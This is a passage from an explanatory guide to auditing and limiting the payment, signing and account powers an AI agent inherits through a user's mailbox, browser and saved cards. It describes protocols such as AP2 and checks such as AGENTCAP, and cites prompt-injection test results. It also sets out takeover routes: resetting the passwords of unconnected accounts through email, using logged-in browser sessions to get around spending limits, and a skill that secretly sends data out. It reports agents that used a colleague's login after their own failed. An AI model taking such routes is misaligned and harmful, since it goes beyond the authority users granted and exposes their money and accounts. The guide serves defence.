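For the second step, the user should open the payment, subscription and membership pages, and go through a checkout up to the last button without pressing it. On sites with one-click buying, reading the settings is safer. The list should also include powers without a price, such as signing a document or inviting a colleague to a paid workspace. If the user can't tell whether an account has a power, they should mark it "unknown" and treat that as a reason to limit the account.

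The largest possible loss is the lowest limit that would stop a payment. That might be the site's own cap, the credit left on the card or the balance in the account. A budget that only sends a warning doesn't count. The user should also note any charges due later, because a 30-day figure can leave out subscription charges. The membership trial in the earlier example cost nothing in its first 30 days but $165 over the year.

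### Account access graphs

The third step is the hardest to do by eye, because one account can open another through a password reset, a shared login or a device. Sven Hammann and other researchers introduced a formal way to trace these routes in 2019, according to Cooper (2024), in *PyTac*, a student project that built software for it. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, restate the definition. An account access graph is a directed graph

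G = (V, E, C), with E ⊆ V × V × C.

V is the set of nodes, which stand for accounts, devices and credentials such as passwords. C is a set of colours. E is the set of coloured arrows between nodes, where an arrow means that the first node helps to open the second. Opening a node requires all the arrows of any one colour that point to it. For example, if a phone opens with either a fingerprint or a PIN, the graph has one colour for "the locked phone and the fingerprint" and another for "the locked phone and the PIN".

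To find what an agent could reach, start with the set R₀ of nodes it already has, and repeat one rule:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : for some colour c, v has arrows of colour c coming in, and all of them start in Rₖ}.

An auditor can tick off on paper every account for which the agent has everything that at least one access route requires. Each newly ticked account may give the agent what it needs to reach others, so the auditor repeats the check until a round adds no accounts.

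The original graphs don't record who has access at a given moment. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends them to show how access changes as people use routes and add or remove credentials. Cooper explains that the extended version separates the accounts someone has access to from those they could gain access to. An agent's settings page shows roughly the first group, but dormant authority can exist in either.

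Hammann and colleagues drew these graphs with 20 people, mostly in their twenties, in 60- to 90-minute interviews. The graphs had 30 to 59 nodes and averaged 43, although the interviewers did not try to list every account. Seven people had at least one cycle, in which accounts give access to one another in a loop. In three cases, two email accounts served as each other's recovery address. An agent disconnected from one of those mailboxes could get back into it through the other.

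### Why an inbox opens accounts the user never connected

Suppose an agent can read a user's mail and operate a web browser, and the user has never connected a particular shop. The agent could still get in:

1. It opens the shop's login page and presses "Forgot password".
2. The shop emails a link or a one-time code to the registered address.
3. The agent reads the message.
4. It opens the link, sets a new password and logs in.

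Only the third step uses access that the user granted, and it requires only permission to read mail. In the graph, the mailbox and the browser each have an arrow of the same colour into the shop because the agent needs both. An agent that can read mail but cannot open web pages cannot finish.

On most large sites, access to a user's email used to be enough to take over their account. *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (Li, Chen and colleagues) examined 239 high-traffic sites with a recovery procedure. It reports that 92.5% relied on email to reset passwords and that 81.1% let anyone with access to the registered mailbox take over the account. (Another tally in the paper gives 97.1% and 89.1%.) The data are from before 2020, and the study left out most banks because an outsider cannot open an account there. About 18% of the sites changed their recovery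 methods over two years, so a user should check the current method for each important account. Pressing "Forgot password" usually shows where the reset link would go.

One-time codes sent by email have the same weakness. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes them as widely used in banking, shopping and social media, especially for account verification and password resets, and notes that their security depends entirely on the mailbox's security. A code protects the user against an agent only if it arrives somewhere the agent can't read. Codes sent by text message don't offer that protection if the messages also appear on a computer the agent operates.

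An agent can also log in through another company's account, which requires no reset. Of the 239 sites, 136 allow this, most often through Facebook or Google. If the agent's browser is logged in to a Google account, the agent may be able to use "Sign in with Google" to get into every site the user has linked to that account.

The scoring rule in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) shows how much a second check adds. A route into an account that needs several factors gets the score of its strongest factor, and an account with several routes gets the score of its weakest route. Suppose a password scores 2, a code sent to a phone scores 3 and an emailed reset link scores 1. Logging in with both the password and the phone code scores 3. But if the emailed link alone can also open the account, the account scores 1, and the phone code adds no protection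 against an agent that has access to the mailbox.

Hammann and colleagues say an account has a "backdoor" if a given attacker can get in through a recovery method but not through the ordinary login alone. They considered attackers who intercept text messages, obtain passwords, guess weak secrets or steal devices. The device thief is closest to an agent with a connected mailbox, because in one of their examples a thief resets passwords from a mail session left open on an unlocked phone.

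A route in the graph shows what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. Resetting a password to get into an unconnected account would be serious overreach, and most agents probably wouldn't try, though in Lim and Neo's audits a few agents whose own login had failed used a colleague's login. The other routes through a mailbox look far more routine to an agent. Opening a login link or a document-signing link takes one click in a message it was asked to read.

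### One household, before and after

In an invented example, Ana lets an agent read her main mailbox so that it can sort messages from her children's school. She has also logged the agent's browser in to a shop, where it compares prices. She hasn't connected anything else. She and her husband, Ben, write down the following:

- The shop account has a saved credit card with $3,000 of credit left, and a gift balance of $120.
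- The app store account is Ben's and charges the same credit card. The store resets his password by email and then asks for a code, which it sends to his phone or, if he chooses, to his email.
- Ben's mailbox uses Ana's address for recovery, and a link sent there is enough to reset his password.
- The charity page has no password. It emails Ana a login link, keeps her debit card on file and accepts up to $1,000 a month from one donor.
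- The e-signature service emails Ana a link to each document. One is waiting for her signature, a guarantee of her niece's rent of $1,400 a month for a year.

The agent starts with its browser, Ana's mailbox and the shop. In the first round, it can use the mailbox and browser to open the charity page, the waiting document and Ben's mailbox. In the second, it can use Ben's mailbox and the browser to open the app store, because both the reset link and the code can go to his email. The third round adds nothing. Ana connected two accounts, but the agent can reach six, including two of Ben's.

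| Power | Agent's route | Check on the way | Most it could cost in 30 days | Change | Cost after the change |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Order goods on the saved card | Shop login | None | $3,000 | Delete the card from the shop | $0 |
| Spend the gift balance | Shop login | None | $120 | Keep | $120 |
| Buy apps and in-app currency | Ana's mail, then Ben's mail | Code to phone or email | The same $3,000 | Disconnect Ana's mailbox; send codes to the phone only | $0 |
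| Donate | Ana's mail | Emailed login link | $1,000 | Disconnect Ana's mailbox | $0 |
| Sign the rent guarantee | Ana's mail | Emailed signing link | $1,400 | Disconnect Ana's mailbox | $0 |
| **All** | | | **$5,520** | | **$120** |

The total counts the credit card once, because the shop and the app store draw on the same $3,000. It assumes that nobody pays down the card during the month and that the niece misses her first payment. The guarantee could eventually cost $16,800, which is more than everything else in the table. It is also among the hardest to undo, because the couple might have to dispute the signature with the landlord. They could return most goods from the shop, but refunds from the charity or the app store would depend largely on their policies.

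Disconnecting the agent from Ana's mailbox removes most of its unneeded access. If Ana had only logged the agent out of the shop, it could have reset the shop password by email and reached the saved card again. If she had only deleted the card from the shop, the agent could still have charged it through the app store. She therefore gives the agent a new mailbox, to which her mail service forwards only the school's messages. No account uses the new address for login or recovery, so the agent can't use it to get into other accounts.

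The couple let the agent keep the shop login because it needs to see delivery prices, which depend on the address. The shop has no way to lock a gift balance, so they accept a possible loss of $120 and plan to spend the balance soon. Ben also keeps Ana's email address for account recovery, since the agent can no longer read her mail.

Removing every recovery route would risk locking the owner out. Hammann and colleagues interviewed one person who had moved abroad, lost an old phone number, and been locked out of two email accounts for 30 days. Radomirović observes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that people have lost access to crucial accounts and cryptocurrency wallets because of missing connections. Because the app store now sends codes only to Ben's phone, he prints a set of backup codes and keeps them in a drawer.

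Afterwards, Ana checks her mail provider's security page to confirm that the old token is gone, then repeats the trace. This time the agent starts with the new mailbox, its browser and the shop, and the first round adds nothing to that list.

### Reviews in organizations

A company can follow the same steps, but different departments usually hold the information. The IT department can export the list of applications that employees have connected to company accounts. The finance department should have a list of who may make purchases, but it may omit spending powers in other software, such as adding paid licences, raising an advertising budget or starting cloud servers. The legal department should know who may sign for the company, and can compare those names with the people and programs that can send or complete documents in the e-signature service.

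For each power, the reviewer records who owns it, which task needs it, when someone last used it and how large a commitment it allows. The person responsible for the budget should then decide whether to keep the power. An employee who built an agent is a poor choice to approve its spending power, for the same reason that employees don't approve their own expenses.

The best measurements of unused access come from cloud computing. The most quoted figure, that accounts use 1% of their permissions, comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. The report also found that over 60% of identities (the accounts of people and programs) had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Programs outnumbered people ten to one, and over 80% of the programs were inactive.

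Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) also found low usage, with more than 90% of identities using less than 5% of the permissions they held. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that 2% of permissions were used and classified half of all permissions as high-risk. The change from 1% to 2% doesn't show an improvement, because it is too small and the reports explain too little about their methods. Microsoft also sells software for managing permissions, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

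Researchers have found something similar in software development. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that, for example, test new code) had more privileges than they needed. The finding comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022).

Unused purchasing and signing powers are probably common too, because administrators grant them in much the same way, but none of the studies measured them. A cloud permission may let a program start a server, which costs money, or only read a file, so the share of unused permissions is a poor measure of how much money is at risk.

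Companies often rely on usage data to decide which permissions to remove. Microsoft recommends cutting permissions back to what past activity shows an identity needs, and granting high-risk ones only on demand. Purchasing powers need more care. A role that renews the company's insurance once a year would look inactive in a 90-day review, and a review based on use would let an agent keep a power it had been using to buy things it shouldn't. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's repeated use shows it needs some access, but doesn't show that permanent access is safe. The reviewer should therefore treat usage data as a prompt to ask whether anyone meant to grant the power.

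Reviewing grants one at a time also misses risky combinations. Suppose one agent can add a supplier to the accounts system and another can approve invoices under $5,000. Each power may be reasonable on its own, but an employee who runs both agents could pay a supplier that nobody else has checked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that limits on combined authority are one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

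Security teams can use attack path analysis to map how an intruder could move from one weakness to another until they reach something valuable. Microsoft's 2024 report found an average of 351 such paths per organization, 84% of which began with something exposed to the internet. An audit for dormant authority has to start instead from the access an agent already holds, and trace paths to purchases and signatures as well as data.

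### What an audit misses

An audit can go out of date because services keep adding features. Microsoft counted about 51,000 cloud permissions in its 2024 report, 22% more than in 2022. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It describes how connectors accumulate permissions because new features ask for additional scopes and developers don't give up the old scopes when they drop a feature. A shop could also introduce one-click buying or a donation button without the user changing a setting.

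A yearly audit, which most participants in Balash and colleagues' study wanted, is therefore a minimum. The relevant part is worth repeating after connecting a new account, saving a card or changing a recovery address, and when a service announces a new way to pay. For an agent used daily, a quick look at the list every three months would catch most connections that are no longer needed.

Other powers are missing from the list because nobody documented them. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) examined agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (9.6%) took actions that the user's request did not permit or need. One of them, "deep-work", was supposed to record periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer and draw a chart. It also instructed the agent to send the report, network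 settings and a history of typed commands to an outside Telegram account. These actions concern data more than money, but a user who relied on a skill's description would overlook a hidden purchase in the same way.

Tools can also hold credentials that don't appear on any settings page the user can see. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, directly or through a credential or tool it can reach. They warn that passwords built into tools and tokens kept by tool servers make an agent's effective authority larger than the authority on record. The user can narrow this gap by deleting the tool and also revoking its access at the service that issued the credential.

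An agent doing the audit would need to log in to every account to inspect its payment settings, and while logged in it would hold all the powers that the audit was meant to find. Companies have made a similar mistake by giving security software more access than it used. According to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*, the security company Permiso found in 2022 that products for checking cloud security used only 11% of the permissions their customers had granted them.

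An agent can help without logging in. The user can copy the text of a settings page, remove card and account numbers, then paste it into a chat and ask which powers it describes. Similarly, participants in a survey by Balash and colleagues installed a browser extension that read Google's list of connected apps on their own computers, without giving the researchers their passwords. An agent can also use a written list of accounts and recovery methods to work out how access to one account could lead to another, though the user should check the result against the accounts.

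The user should keep the finished audit on paper or in a file that no connected agent can read, because it lists which accounts hold money, which checks are missing and which mailbox gives access to the other accounts.

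## How to limit the authority an agent inherits

An audit often finds a power that the user can't remove entirely because the task needs part of it. An agent that reorders nappies must be able to pay for them, but it doesn't need to be able to buy a plane ticket. Telling the agent about this limit may not be enough. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop receives a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent provider's systems. A limit is more reliable if it can be seen and enforced outside the agent, for example by the shop, the card issuer or a separate program that checks each action.

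### Separate accounts and narrower credentials

The simplest limit is to give the agent its own account. A company can give its purchasing agent an account that allows it to view suppliers' prices but not place orders, and a household can open a second shop account with no saved card. The service applies its normal permission checks to that account and logs the agent's activity separately. The agent can still do whatever the second account allows, including accepting terms, and it may not have access to the user's member prices and order history.

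If the agent has to use the user's own account, RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, can limit a token more narrowly than an ordinary scope. Instead of a general label such as "payments", the agent's software sends a structured list of the actions it is requesting. For a payment, this can include the amount, the currency and the payee, such as €123.50 to one merchant. The user approves those details, the authorization server ties them to the token, and the payment service should refuse anything that doesn't match. But RFC 9396 supplies only a common format, and each service has to define the details it accepts, so a user can't rule out subscriptions unless the service provides a way to express that.

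In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a credential that names both the user and the agent, lists what the user has delegated and has a signature the service can verify. They argue that the service also needs information about the agent's limits. In one of their examples, an agent that can only read text logs in to a medical portal with a physician's access. The portal treats the agent as able to review everything, including a specialist's video. The agent's diagnosis includes a standard note that it didn't use all the information, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

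A shop could read "may search but not order" from such a credential in the same way, but it would still have to check the restriction and act on it. Someone also has to turn the user's words into rules that software can apply. Luitel suggests that the user approve these rules before the agent starts, and that the provider keep the original request so that investigators can compare the two.

A system can also record a permission correctly but issue a credential that omits its limits. Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey research on permission rules, delegation, action checks and control of information in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service can check that credential properly and still deliver the summary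 to Bob.

### Powers that both the user and the agent hold

Company agents often serve many people through one powerful account. An intern could ask such an agent to add paid software licences that the intern isn't allowed to buy, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, prevent this by letting an agent act only where several permissions overlap. In simplified form:

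permitted actions = U ∩ D ∩ S

U is what the user may do, D is what the user has delegated to the agent, and S is what the agent's current session covers. In the paper's example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open a folder of engineering documents because Bob may view it, the hour hasn't passed, and the agent's session belongs to the engineering department. If Bob loses access to the folder, the agent loses it too, without anyone having to find and revoke a token. The paper's model can also require several people to approve a delegation, which would suit large company purchases.

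The rule does much less for a consumer with a saved card. The consumer may buy anything the shop sells, so U excludes no purchases. If the consumer has delegated everything, D excludes none either. The rule removes dormant authority only if the delegation leaves out buying.

### Virtual cards and spending caps

A virtual card is an extra card number that draws on the user's ordinary card or bank account. Depending on the issuer, the user can restrict it to one payment, one merchant, a set period or a maximum amount, and the issuer declines charges outside those limits. The shop stores the virtual number instead of the user's main card number. This works at most shops that take cards, even if they don't know an agent is involved.

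The kind of cap can matter more than its size. In the earlier example of an unwanted order, membership and monthly gift, a virtual card with a cap of $40 a month would allow every charge, because the most expensive month totals $36. The user would still lose $256 over the year. A cap of $40 on the card's total spending would limit the loss to $36, because the remaining $4 would not cover either of the February charges ($15 and $5).

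Even a tight cap on a card doesn't cover gift balances, loyalty points or another card saved in the same account. The issuer usually sees the merchant and the amount but not the items, so it can't tell an order for eggs from an order for wine at the same price. Declining a renewal charge doesn't cancel the membership, so the seller may claim the user still owes the money.

### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

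A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy, within stated limits such as amount and payee. Google announced a standard for these records, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, now develops the specification. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker.

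AP2 divides the record into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the one that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet. If the user will be away, both begin as "open" mandates, which contain only limits. The agent later adds "closed" mandates for one specific order.

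The sample data in the documentation describes a purchase of limited-edition gold trainers:

1. The agent drafts the limits: one pair of these trainers, from one named shop, for at most $200, within one hour.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the user the limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both open mandates. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
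3. The agent puts together the order. The shop signs a checkout record that lists one pair for $199, with returns accepted for 30 days.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's checkout record, which prevents anyone from attaching them to a different order.
5. The wallet compares the payment with the user's limits. The price is under $200 and the payee is the named shop, so the wallet issues a token for this payment.
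6. The shop compares the goods with the checkout mandate and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and signs a payment receipt. The shop signs a receipt for the order.

If the trainers had cost $201, the wallet would have had to reject the payment. The shop would have had to refuse a second pair, because the items must match the user's list exactly. The same rule would block an unrequested extra in the basket, such as the "Packaging" in the DECEPTICON experiments, provided the shop listed it as an item.

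When the user is present, they approve the final order instead of a set of limits. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, notes that an ordinary checkout can often replace this process. AP2 is therefore most useful when the agent buys while the user is away.

### What a valid mandate can still allow

AP2 can enforce only the limits that a mandate contains, and the limit on payees is optional. If the mandates for the trainers had left out both the shop and the list of items, the agent could have spent up to $200 on anything at any shop that accepted the mandates. A user who asked for "running shoes under $200" could easily approve such a mandate, because the approval screen would show the right amount but not the missing limits.

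Repeat purchases carry a similar risk. In AP2, a user can let an agent reuse a payment mandate, for example once a month for up to 12 payments. With a limit of $200 per payment, the agent could spend $2,400 in a year. A total budget of $1,000 would stop it after five $200 payments, but the budget is optional too.

Limits also fail when agents don't share a count of purchases. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents. Each obeys the one-item limit, but the user receives two items. A retry after a lost connection can have the same result. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before ordering, so that no other agent can use the same permission. They also warn that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel an order it has already submitted.

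*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) catalogues 48 security threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. No complete public deployment was available, so the researchers built a test system and demonstrated all eight there, along with ways to reduce them. The study shows that these attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against real shops.

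The main weakness Aviv and colleagues identify arises before anyone signs. Signatures protect a mandate from later changes, but not the product details, messages and tool results the agent relied on to draft the mandate or choose the order. If that information is false, the agent can buy something the user didn't want even though every signature is valid. An agent that misunderstands the request could produce the same result without an attacker.

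AP2's records would make it easier to establish what the user approved and what the agent bought, but they don't prevent or refund a purchase. The specification leaves out how to resolve disputes and how long companies must keep the evidence, and Luitel points out that AP2 has no rule for who bears the loss. If a user approved limits that were too broad, the signed mandate may help the shop, because it proves that the order was within those limits.

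US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's request to the shop's and payment service's records. NIST plans to begin its agent identity project with agents inside organizations, leaving most consumer shopping agents for later.

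### Other agent payment protocols

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 so that people could buy from shops inside a chat. In its original design, the customer confirms the order, and a payment company issues a token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount, for a limited time. The shop then charges the token through its payment processor. This resembles AP2's version for a user who is present. The token stops a shop or an agent from reusing the card elsewhere, but it doesn't help a customer who confirms an order without reading it.

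Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, mainly helps a shop identify which agent is visiting. Approved agents sign their web requests, so the shop can distinguish them from other automated traffic and see whether they are browsing or paying. The signature doesn't limit what the agent may buy, so a recognized agent can still order the wrong thing. A shop would therefore need to combine the protocol with a spending limit or a mandate.

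### Checks before each action

Before an action takes effect, a separate program can also compare it with a list of what the agent may do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built AGENTCAP, a system that does this each time an agent tries to use a tool. The agent names the tool and states its purpose for using it. AGENTCAP then checks whether the policy allows that purpose, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether important details came from a source trusted under the policy. If every check passes, AGENTCAP issues a signed permit for that action, which a second program verifies before the tool runs.

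In the sample policy for a bank, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must have permission to check the balance first. The recipient must also appear in trusted information, such as the user's request, so the agent can't send money to an account number found only in an untrusted document.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two sets of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and ran each configuration once. The last column shows how much the share of ordinary tasks completed fell in runs without an attack.

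| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks were only meant to produce a misleading written reply, which a check on tools can't stop. Others used details that the policy did not protect.

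These results are weaker evidence about overreach, where nobody plants a false instruction. The researchers wrote one policy for banking rather than one for each request, and the agent states its own purpose. In the egg order, the word "eggs" came from the user, so a check on where the product name came from might well have passed. The policy for that task would have had to forbid buying altogether to stop the order.

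AGENTCAP can also become too strict after a mistake. It gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after a refused request. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for sending money. The agent would need 79 normal actions to qualify again under the published formula.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a similar check on payments alone, using a program that compared each transfer with the agent's written limits. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models, with and without the program.

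Three of the settings allowed payments only to listed recipients. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs paid someone who wasn't on the list, compared with none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let legitimate payments through, and 25,370 of the runs with it included a successful payment. Because many runs reused messages from the same contest session, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the failure rate with the check at 0.38% per session. A single session produced 67 of the 140 failures without the check.

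In another setting, the agent had no right to pay, like an agent asked only to compare prices, but the prompt told the model to try a transfer anyway. Money moved in 5,362 of 22,320 runs without the check and in none of 20,109 runs with it. Uchibeke acknowledges that the second result follows from the design, because the check blocks every payment when the limits allow none.

The study tested one payment tool in a simulated bank and ran each configuration once. It included no ordinary customer requests, so it can't show how often the check would block a payment the customer wanted. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the check, though the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and the data are public. Most importantly for dormant authority, the check establishes only that a payment fits the rules, so a payment to an approved shop can still be one the user never requested.

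Zhou and Zhang argue that task limits should also influence the agent's plan. If an agent plans to join a membership program to see a price, even a strict check might allow it to join because the plan requires it. They therefore propose that the agent look for a way to do the task within its existing permissions while it is still planning.

### Why a logged-in browser defeats most of these limits

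Tokens, mandates and tool checks work only if the agent has to use them. In a logged-in browser, the agent can use the shop's normal checkout, which doesn't require a mandate. An agent that has both a limited payment tool and the user's browser session can therefore spend as much as the session allows.

Uchibeke lists bypassable checks as one way such systems fail, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that nobody can bypass the checked tools. Neither study tested an agent that also had a logged-in browser. The table applies the limits to that case.

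| Limit | Buying in a logged-in browser | Accepting free terms in a logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account with no card or balance | Stops most purchases | Usually no effect |
| Narrow token, or one that names the agent | No effect, because the browser doesn't use it | No effect |
| Capped virtual card as the only saved card | Limits the amount | No effect |
| AP2 mandate | No effect if the shop also accepts the saved card | No effect |
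| Check on the agent's tools | Works only if it covers the browser | Works only if it recognizes the acceptance |

Researchers have begun to extend checks to browsers. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the browser's requests and links actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. Such a system needs an accurate description of what each site's requests do, and a site can change those requests. Until these tools are common, people who use browser agents can better protect themselves by using a separate browser profile logged in only to the accounts the task needs and replacing their usual saved card with a virtual one that has a low total cap.

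### Few limits cover accepting terms

A bank or a wallet can check the number in a price, but an arbitration clause or an indemnity doesn't give it a number to check. AP2 defines mandates for checkouts and payments but none for accepting terms. A checkout record can include the shop's return policy, but AP2's checkout limits cover only the shop and the items, so a user can't use them to rule out automatic renewal or arbitration.

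AP2 lets others define new kinds of limits, and a company that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed. Someone could create a limit on renewal terms, and shops that couldn't check it would have to refuse the order or bring the user back to approve it. For this to work widely, shops would need to describe their terms in a form that software can compare.

Zhou and Zhang's related proposal is to give each tool a description of the data it may send and the changes it may make to other systems, so that a separate program could compare these effects with what the user has permitted. The description of a sign-up tool, for example, could include the fact that it starts a renewing contract. Someone would have to write each description accurately and update it whenever the tool changed. For now, the most dependable limit on accepting terms is to leave the final click to the user, as Google's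 browser agent sometimes does.
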